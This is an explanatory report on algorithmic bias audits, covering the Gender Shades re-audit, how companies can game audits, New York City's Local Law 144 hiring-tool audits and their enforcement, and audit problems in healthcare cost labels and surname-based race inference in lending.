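Engineers who notice a problem may not have the time or their managers' support to fix it. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies and surveyed another 267 people in the industry. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot of priority, while 36% said fairness got none. Interviewees often worked on fairness in their own time, and most said their companies did not generally reward them for it. The researchers had deliberately approached teams whose products had received bad publicity, so the people on them were probably more motivated than most.

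About half of the respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their team found serious problems only after launch. One software engineer said that a team learns its product is unfair when "someone raises hell online".

Many teams also lacked the data to check for themselves, because they didn't know their users' race or sex. Companies that sell software to American schools, for example, usually aren't allowed to collect such information about individual pupils. A team working on hiring built a tool that guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided against using it because it was unreliable.

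Finding a remedy was hard too. Among respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more data. That remedy worked for Suresh and Guttag's smile detector but failed for their hiring model. Even when more data would help, a team may not know what to collect. One image-captioning system kept misidentifying celebrities from some countries, but nobody on the team knew what the missing Taiwanese celebrities looked like. It could also take two weeks to find out whether a new batch of data was large enough.

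Teams feared that a thorough repair would have side effects, since users notice when a familiar product changes. Several therefore preferred small patches, such as blocking certain outputs, but some of these patches harmed other users. Simple changes did sometimes work well. For example, one captioning system often labelled female doctors as nurses, so its makers had it use "healthcare professional" for both jobs.

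Records can help employees who already want to act. A manager of a translation product told Holstein and colleagues that a hundred examples of the same failure would make it much easier to persuade coworkers to fix it. Those interviews took place before most laws on AI existed, and companies may take fairness more seriously now. But Das and colleagues found in 2025 that developers using fairness tools still had trouble choosing a method and checking the results.

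### What happened after a public audit

Publicity can give a company a motive to reduce bias that its own records do not. In 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that classify a person's sex from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (whose product is called Face++). *Gender Shades* (2018) reports that the products were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Even the best of the three misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* web page.

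The three companies received the findings in December 2017, about two months before the public did. In August 2018 Raji, who later led the proposal for internal audits, and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs. They added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table shows each product's overall error rate and the gap, in percentage points, between the groups it classified worst and best.

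| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved as well. But their gaps in 2018 were about as large as the named companies' gaps had been before the audit, which suggests being named made a difference. Naming several competitors at once may have helped, because a company that did nothing would have looked worse than its rivals.

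The companies did not have the test photographs during this period, so they could not train their products on them. They could still choose flattering ways to measure their products. IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence. The repeat audit found an error rate of 17.0% for the same group.

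The repair also covered only one task. When the US government's standards institute later tested 189 face recognition algorithms, it found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. IBM created a new problem when it tried to diversify its data, by building a dataset from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

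This is the clearest case of an audit leading to repairs, but the repairs also served the companies' commercial interests, because better results for darker-skinned women made the products more accurate overall. A lender that would lose 7% of its profits by equalising true positive rates, as in the credit score study, has more reason to resist. Even in face analysis, Amazon responded by publicly attacking the research methods.

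Some companies act on the bias they find without publicising it. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* describes how Amazon discovered that its tool for analysing CVs was biased against women and eventually shut it down. The public learned about it only a few years later, from a Reuters journalist. Internal findings can lead a company to stop using a harmful system, but outsiders can't count on hearing about it or check what happened to the people the system had already assessed.

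### Passing an audit by cheating

Buolamwini and Gebru tested the face analysis products as a customer would, by sending in photographs and reading the results. This kind of test works only if the company gives auditors the same results as other customers.

Suppose a regulator sends the mortgage bank 200 test applications, 100 from each group. The bank's real model would approve 56% of group A and 44% of group B. If the bank recognises the test, it can turn 12 of its refusals in group B into approvals, so that both groups have a selection rate of 56%, while still using the old model for its real customers. The regulator can't detect this from the 200 answers, because an honest bank with a fairer model could have given the same ones.

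Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, point out that regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, which gives a company time to prepare. Demographic parity is the easiest measure to fake because it depends only on the decisions, not on whether they were right. The researchers cite a case in which scientists found inconsistencies in data that Meta, Facebook's owner, had given them. In another case, critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study. These discrepancies don't prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, but they show that auditors can't assume they are examining the system the public uses.

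Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that auditors use what they already know about the task. The regulator could collect records of 200 past borrowers from other lenders, including whether each one repaid, and ask the bank's model to assess them. It would then check whether the answers are fair and also whether they are accurate enough to have come from a real lending model. Formally, it accepts a model h as plausible only if

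L(h, Dₐ) < τ,

where Dₐ is the auditor's labelled data, L is the model's error on those data, and τ is the largest error the auditor will tolerate.

If these 200 borrowers resemble the applicants in the earlier example, the bank's real model makes 40 mistakes. The bank doesn't know who repaid, so when it approves 12 more people from group B, it will mostly pick people who defaulted. If it picks them at random from those it refused, it makes about 49 mistakes. A regulator would catch the bank if it tolerated 45 mistakes, but not if it tolerated 60. The bank could do better than random by choosing borderline applicants, so the regulator needs a fairly strict limit. But if the limit is too strict, the regulator will accuse honest banks whose models are mediocre.

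The regulator must keep its repayment records secret, because a public benchmark is a poor defence against cheating. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that if a company knows which models the auditor considers plausible, it can always choose answers that look fair and honest, provided that such answers exist. In the example, the bank would approve the eight repayers in group B whom it had wrongly refused, then four defaulters. This would reduce its mistakes from 40 to 36, so the fake answers would look fairer and more accurate than the real ones.

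An auditor with secret data can limit how much unfairness a company hides, but can't prevent all of it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues showed that the probability of catching a company that changes as few answers as possible depends on how far the auditor's records are from the nearest set of answers with equal selection rates, compared with the tolerance τ. If the groups in the records repay at nearly the same rate, faked equality looks normal and the auditor will almost never detect it. The auditor has a better chance when repayment rates differ widely, because equal selection rates then require many answers that contradict the records.

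This analysis assumes that the company can recognise every test question and sees them all before answering. An auditor who poses as an ordinary customer and sends questions one at a time makes cheating harder. The analysis also assumes that the auditor's labels are right. If the labels came from employers who had ignored good older applicants, an honest employer with a fair model would give different answers and might appear to be cheating.

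With fairness constraints, somebody would still have to check which model is making the decisions, because a company could show a regulator a model that satisfies a constraint and use another one for its customers.

### Who pays the auditor?

A company can also hire an undemanding auditor instead of cheating. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, paid the auditing firm ORCAA to examine one of its assessments. According to Brookings, ORCAA read the assessment's documentation and talked to HireVue's staff and outside stakeholders, but did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and made people accept a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the audit itself.

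Critics call it audit washing when a narrow or vague audit is used to make a system look approved. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that this could happen if AI audits come to resemble the certificates companies obtain for their environmental and social conduct, because it is often unclear what those certificates cover.

Brookings blames this on auditors depending on their clients for money. It contrasts HireVue's audit with a more thorough audit of the hiring company pymetrics, done by university researchers who received their funding before they reported any results. Two audits can't establish that money made the difference, but auditors have an obvious incentive to report fewer problems, because clients may not rehire those who find too many.

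Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, but Brookings describes three things that keep those accountants fairly honest. Their reputation suffers if they miss a fraud, as Ernst & Young's did after it overlooked an alleged $2 billion fraud at the German company Wirecard. Professional standards limit what they may leave out. Investors can sue them for negligence, and government bodies can check their work. Bias auditors face much less pressure. A company doesn't go bankrupt because its algorithm discriminates, and the people it harms rarely have the data to prove it. Financial auditing is still an imperfect model, since these safeguards didn't prevent the failure at Wirecard.

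Brookings proposes rules to make bias auditors more independent. The audited company should pay before it sees the results and have no other business with the auditor. The auditor should decide what to publish, apart from narrow exceptions for trade secrets that both sides agree on in advance. Auditors should have direct access to data, code or trained models, choose a representative sample of models themselves, and look for signs of manipulation instead of assuming good faith. Access to the model the company actually uses, along with a log of its past decisions, would make it much harder for the company to give the auditor special answers.

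Published standards would help readers tell a real audit from a superficial one. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that outside auditors check systems against set criteria, as financial auditors do, but notes that the industry has no agreed standards or official certification bodies. IEEE has since published a standard on bias that gives auditors a common list of things to look for, but companies can still hire auditors who don't look hard.

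Even a company that gives an independent auditor full access can publish an honest report and change nothing, just as the bank recorded its impact ratio of 0.79 and did nothing about it. A duty to act would require the company to fix the problem, justify it or stop using the system by a certain date. But if every finding creates an obligation, companies have a reason not to look. Holstein and colleagues met a similar fear when recruiting people to interview. Many refused, partly because they worried that the press would identify their employer. A duty to act is therefore likely to work better if audits are compulsory, as they are in New York City for some hiring tools.

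## What did New York's compulsory hiring audits show?

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023, under Local Law 144. It was the first government to require them for commercial systems. Employers have to publish the results but don't have to act on them, so the law is a test of what compulsory disclosure achieves by itself.

### What employers have to publish

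The city passed the law in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, then held two rounds of public comment and delayed the start twice, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the audit on its website, and notify applicants. The notice must come ten business days before the employer uses the tool, according to DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

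The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify candidates. It applies only if the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a manager's judgement. Suppose two shops rent the same program for scoring CVs. The first bases 40% of its decision on the score, 30% on an interview and 30% on experience, so it needs an audit. The second gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, so it doesn't. Applicants can't see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool.

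If a tool picks candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median score for the whole dataset. The auditor then calculates impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

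The median is a strange choice of cut-off because, as *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out, employers set their own thresholds. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and these are 14 men and 6 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43, which the published audit would not include.

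Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide differences between jobs. An employer can post an audit that includes none of its own applicants. If there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant result, auditors may use test data, which the rules define only as data that did not come from real use of the tool.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking it. But other laws against discrimination still apply, and a published ratio could help someone sue under them. An employer that fails to audit its tool or publish the results risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, though the law does not specify whether a violation means a tool, an applicant or a job advertisement. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a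 year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer with bad results might therefore prefer to risk the fine.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Surveys suggest that hiring software of this kind is widespread, so these numbers are surprisingly low.

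The study does not show how many of the other 373 employers, 95% of the sample, broke the law. The number could be anywhere from zero to 373. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs did not carry enough weight for the law to apply. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or posted the audit somewhere the students did not find it. Employers may also send their notices by email or post, so the lack of a notice on a website proves little. Some had perhaps never heard of the law, or had commissioned an audit and kept it private to avoid trouble. Narrowing the range would require investigating what software each employer uses and how.

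Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, a term that describes what the public knows about an employer rather than what the employer has done. The situation also makes the published audits hard to interpret, because employers with good results have more reason to publish. Nearly all the impact ratios they found were above 0.8, which could mean that the tools are fair or that employers withheld the worse audits.

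The low number of notices also makes it harder for applicants to avoid unfair tools, which the law was supposed to help them do. Even an applicant who gets a notice may have little choice. Employers don't have to offer a human assessment unless another law requires one, for example because of a disability, so the only sure way to avoid the software is not to apply.

### What the published audits contained

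Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for every published audit. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had one, although an industry report estimates that more than 98% use software to process applications.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This figure and Wright and colleagues' earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8 can both be right, because an audit can contain many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be counted in the 53%. If an audit contains 20 ratios, and each has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. The calculation is only illustrative, because real ratios are not independent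 of one another and the two studies covered different audits.

For the same reason, the 53% does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. Some of the low ratios may be the chance differences in small groups that Ferrara warned about. All the ratios below 0.8 were for race or for combinations of race and sex, and none were for sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

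Some audits revealed nothing about the tool. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in one case the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores give everyone the same chance of being above the median, so with enough imaginary applicants every impact ratio will be close to 1, no matter how the tool treats real people. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

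Three quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, but readers often couldn't tell whose. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue's tools with some identical results, probably because the auditor, DCI Consulting Group, had reused the same analysis. This is legal because the law lets employers pool applicant data. Of all the audits, 54% included an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition because every group is compared with the one that has the highest rate. Most of these were also DCI's audits of HireVue tools, which did not always use the group with the highest rate for comparison.

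In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose it. In 62%, they could not find the kind of job, which the law does not require. Employers also tended to overwrite old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of these successors reused data from the same period, and others added newer data or replaced the old, so a change in a ratio may not mean that the tool had changed. Nobody can therefore tell from the audits whether hiring in New York has become fairer.

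Some companies nevertheless made strong claims. One software vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

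### How much can missing data hide?

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Auditors have to report the number of these applicants, but they leave them out of the selection rates and impact ratios. In several audits, the applicants left out far outnumbered those included.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants did not state their group. If all x belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie somewhere in this range:

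s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x).

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. The published impact ratio for women would be 0.90. The table shows how that ratio would change under different assumptions about those 20 applicants, if the men's selection rate stays at 50%.

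| Assumption about the 20 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audits | 45/100 = 45% | 0.90 |
| All women, none selected | 45/120 = 38% | 0.75 |
| All women, all selected | 65/120 = 54% | 1.08 |
| Half women, none of those women selected | 45/110 = 41% | 0.82 |
| Half women, all of those women selected | 55/110 = 50% | 1.00 |

In the extreme case where all the unknown applicants are women, the ratio could be above or below 0.8. If they resemble the known applicants, half are women and the ratio stays above 0.8. But this also depends on the men's selection rate. If the tool had selected all ten unknown men and none of the unknown women, the ratio would again be 0.75.

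Across all the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption. Under the milder assumption, that the unknown applicants belong to each group in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Neither figure estimates how many ratios really are below 0.8. The extreme assumption can't hold for every group at once, since the same missing people can't all be women and all be men, and Gerchick and colleagues think it is unlikely to hold in practice. But they also found reasons in earlier research to doubt the milder one, because people who decline to state their race may differ from people who answer.

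For very small groups, the published ratio is almost meaningless. Suppose a tool selected two of five Native Hawaiian applicants, and another 20 applicants had not stated their race. If all 20 were Native Hawaiian, the group's actual selection rate could be anywhere from 8%, if none of them were selected, to 88%, if all of them were.

An employer can narrow the range without asking anyone's race or sex, because it knows how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If the tool selected 9 of the 20 in the example and all 20 were women, the women's rate would be 54/120, or 45%, and the impact ratio would remain 0.90. The ratio could still be lower if the nine were all men and the other eleven all women. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish selection rates for applicants who did not state their group, though the law does not require this.

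### The city found one problem and the state at least 17

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reported on how DCWP had enforced the law during its first two years. Timko and Schmidt describe the report in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They have an interest in how the city enforces the law because they work for DCI, which sells hiring audits and produced some of those Gerchick and colleagues criticised.

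DCWP reviewed 32 companies, taken from lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and found one problem. The state's auditors then reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review covered employers that should have published one but did not.

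According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook in these reviews or consulted the city's technology office. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that DCWP was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources. She also said it had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

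That was partly because complaints did not get through. When the state's auditors tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Applicants who never got a notice may also not know that software assessed them. The state's auditors concluded that the agency could investigate without a complaint but rarely did, although Wright and colleagues had thought it lacked that power.

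DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and check whether companies renew their audits every year. But it refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also declined to fully investigate the possible violations the state had found, though it may look into some of them. These refusals matter more than the promises, because even with a better complaints system, DCWP won't find employers whose applicants don't know they have anything to complain about.

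The agency has since become much more aggressive, though mostly on other matters. Sam Levine became its commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a lawsuit against a delivery company and a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees, but it mentions no case under Local Law 144. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) described enforcement of the law as quiet and named no penalty under it.

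This may change. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities, notes that the agency now has more money and staff, and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

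### Which problems could a better law solve?

Many of the problems come from the way New York wrote this law, which requires the median as a cut-off, lets employers decide whether they need an audit, and allows auditors to make up the scores. A bias audit law doesn't have to do any of these things. Gerchick and colleagues made ten recommendations for future laws. The table shows some of them, along with a problem that each would leave unsolved.

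| Problem in New York | Proposed repair | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows which employers should have published an audit | Employers must register an audit with the agency before using a tool | Some may claim that their tool is not covered |
| Audits are hard to find, and new ones replace old ones | A public archive, a standard format and version numbers for tools | An archive can't correct a poor audit |
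| The median is not the cut-off employers use | Report differences between groups at every possible cut-off | Few people from small groups score near the top |
| Readers can't tell whose data an audit used | Explain how the auditor collected and combined the data, perhaps in a datasheet | Some employers have too few applicants for a useful audit of their own |
| Auditors ignore applicants who did not state their group | Publish their selection rate and the range of possible impact ratios | The range may be too wide to settle anything |
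| Auditors declare that a tool has passed by their own standards | Publish guidelines for reaching a verdict | Somebody has to choose the standard |

They also want audits to cover more kinds of discrimination, such as by age or disability. Earlier research they cite found that industry lobbying had helped keep these out of the law. Auditors would get more access to the software, for example by running their own tests without seeing its secret parameters. Companies would have to name the people who reviewed the results and explain how they decide what to change.

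Other problems would affect almost any law that requires bias audits. Applicants can refuse to state their race, and some groups will always be small. Employers have a reason not to look too closely if an audit could expose them to a lawsuit. Most employers rent their hiring software, so neither they nor their auditors can easily inspect how it works, and a city has little power over a software company based elsewhere. An audit of one tool leaves out the managers and other software that affect who gets the job.

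None of the ten recommendations sets a minimum impact ratio. A minimum of 0.8 would give employers a reason to fix a tool or stop using it, and would bring the audit close to a fairness constraint. It would also give them more reason to pool their data with employers who have better results, choose favorable test data, or claim that their tool isn't covered by the law. A city that wanted a minimum would therefore need to make most of the other changes first. Requiring software companies to build the constraint into their tools would not solve the problem of missing data either, because engineers can't check that selection rates are equal when many applicants' groups are unknown.

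## What makes bias audits hard in medicine, lending and criminal justice?

New York's law requires every auditor to do the same calculation. That is workable in hiring, because nearly all applicants want an interview and the employer knows whom it picked. In medicine, lending and criminal justice, auditors first need enough knowledge of the field to work out which outcome matters, whom to compare and which mistakes do harm. A false positive can mean an unnecessary blood test, a loan that goes bad or several months in jail. It can also be unclear whom to compare. Andreswari, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and Mendling (2026) point out in *Fairness in Healthcare Processes* that the law protects emergency patients from age discrimination, yet age can be a sound medical reason to treat someone differently.

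### Medicine: choosing the label

Many American hospitals give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores from the program were in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

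The program did not use race, but at the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. The cause was the label the program predicted, which was the cost of a patient's care in the following year. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a doctor, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

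An auditor who compared the scores with the program's own label would have found almost nothing wrong.

| What the auditor compares | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses, at the cut-off for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

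At the same score, costs differed between the two races by only 3% or 4%. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the program would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is easy to measure and the program predicted it well. A fairness constraint requiring equal costs at the same score for both races would have changed very little, since the scores nearly met it already.

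To estimate the harm, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real program could match this result, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the program was trying to predict. In a more realistic test, they trained new models on different labels and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

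| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The model trained to predict illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but the patients it selected accounted for less of the spending. An insurer that wants to cut its bills could therefore defend using cost as the training label, but a doctor who wants to treat the sickest people could not. An auditor has to know the programme's purpose before calling either label wrong.

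Human oversight corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with the same scores. When the researchers told the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. Switching to a label that combined health with cost cut this excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

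The researchers could find the cause because they had the program's inputs, label and scores, linked to medical records that measured illness directly. Auditors rarely have all of this. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* at least prompts them to check whether the prediction target is an appropriate stand-in for what patients need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a statistical tool could pick the least distorted of the three labels using data from only 1,024 patients. Someone still has to think of the alternative labels and collect them.

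### The steps of a medical audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts the five stages of Raji and colleagues' internal audit for hospitals. This version is for doctors as well as developers, because a hospital that can't change a program can still decide when to use it. The paper includes an example audit of software that detects broken hips.

| Stage | What the auditors do | In the hip-fracture audit |
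|---|---|---|
| Scoping | State what the system is for and how it should improve care | Detect fractures so that patients reach hospital beds and surgery sooner |
| Mapping | Trace the steps of care around the system and rank what could go wrong | Score each risk from 1 to 4 for severity and for frequency |
| Artifact collection | Gather data, datasheets, earlier test results and, if possible, the model | Obtain the test images, the model and its design documents |
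| Testing | Study individual errors, compare groups of patients and try to make the system fail | Notice errors on abnormal bones, then label every such case |
| Reflection | Decide whether to keep, change, limit or withdraw the system | Monitor the problem and perhaps exclude deformed hips |

The auditors then plan a repeat audit. They can also agree in advance that the hospital will immediately stop using the system if its performance falls below a set minimum.

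In the hip-fracture audit, the software was wrong in 2.5% of all cases but in 50% of cases with abnormal bones or joints. The auditors noticed this because they looked at the errors one by one and knew what a diseased hip looks like. Comparing men with women or one race with another would not have revealed it. Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem in software that detects collapsed lungs. It did much worse on patients without a chest drain, the treatment for a collapsed lung, than on patients who already had one. The software had partly learned to recognise the drain, so it was least reliable for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

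This procedure might have caught the cost label, because scoping makes auditors write down what the system should achieve for patients, and predicting bills accurately is a poor description of that. But auditors who then tested only for errors in predicting cost would have missed it. Liu and colleagues also admit that few people have both the medical and the technical skills for such an audit. Limiting a system can also do harm, since patients who are handled differently may get worse care than everyone else.

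### Lending: working out who belongs to which group

The hospital knew its patients' race because they had reported it. American mortgage lenders also have to collect this information, but the law generally bars other lenders, such as credit card and car loan companies, from asking for it. Lenders and regulators therefore infer race from an applicant's surname and address. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses census data to calculate

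P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

where r is a race, s a surname and g a neighbourhood, and the sum runs over all races r′. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to race r, and P(g | r) is the share of everyone of race r who lives in that neighbourhood.

Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. If one in 100,000 Black Americans and four in 100,000 white Americans live in her neighbourhood, then taking her address into account lowers the probability that she is Black from 60% to 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4), or 27%.

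The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each race, which is false when relatives live near one another. According to *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a newer model, the method misclassified 15.1% of Florida voters and often labelled minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as white. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) notes that when a woman takes the surname of a husband of another race, her surname reflects his race and not hers. This biases an audit if such name changes are common, if they make the correct inference much less likely, and if the women who make them have different outcomes from other women of their race.

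Random errors in labelling applicants' race would make disparities look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. If 20% of the people an auditor labels as Black are really white, and 5% of those labelled as white are really Black, the measured approval rates are 69% for white applicants and 54% for Black applicants, and the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 15. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that the same mixing affects the more elaborate statistical models regulators use, even when race is inferred with high overall accuracy.

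When auditors infer race from addresses, their errors usually aren't random, because address is related to income as well as race. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, imagine a richer neighbourhood with 70 loan applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poorer one with those numbers reversed. An auditor who knows only the addresses assigns everyone in the richer neighbourhood to group A and everyone else to group B. If the lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, the true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, but the auditor measures 100% and 0%.

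The auditor could instead count each person in the richer neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B, and the reverse in the poorer one. The table compares the two methods, using Chen and colleagues' examples in the first two rows and a variation on them in the third.

| Approval rates in the richer and poorer neighbourhoods | True gap | Gap if everyone gets the likelier group | Gap if everyone counts fractionally |
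|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% for both groups | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Group A: 70% and 20%. Group B: 80% and 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Group A: 80% and 30%. Group B: 70% and 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Assigning everyone to the likelier group exaggerates the gap in all three cases. Fractional counting is exact if the lender treats neighbours alike. Otherwise, Chen and colleagues proved that with a large sample it misstates the approval rate of group u by

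−E[Cov(member of u, approved | Z)] / P(u),

where Z is the information the auditor uses, here the address. In the third row, belonging to group A raises an applicant's chance of approval by 10 points within each neighbourhood. The covariance is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.021, and dividing it by group A's share of applicants, one half, gives 4.2 points. The auditor puts group A's approval rate 4.2 points too low and group B's 4.2 points too high. This is awkward, because a lender that favours one race over another among neighbours is the kind an auditor most wants to catch, and fractional counting makes it look fairer than it is.

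Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications for which they knew the applicants' real race. Using only addresses, they found that assigning people to a group overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while fractional counting understated them. Raising the probability required to assign someone to a group from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63% and overstated the gaps more. An auditor could therefore make a lender look better or worse by choosing a different threshold.

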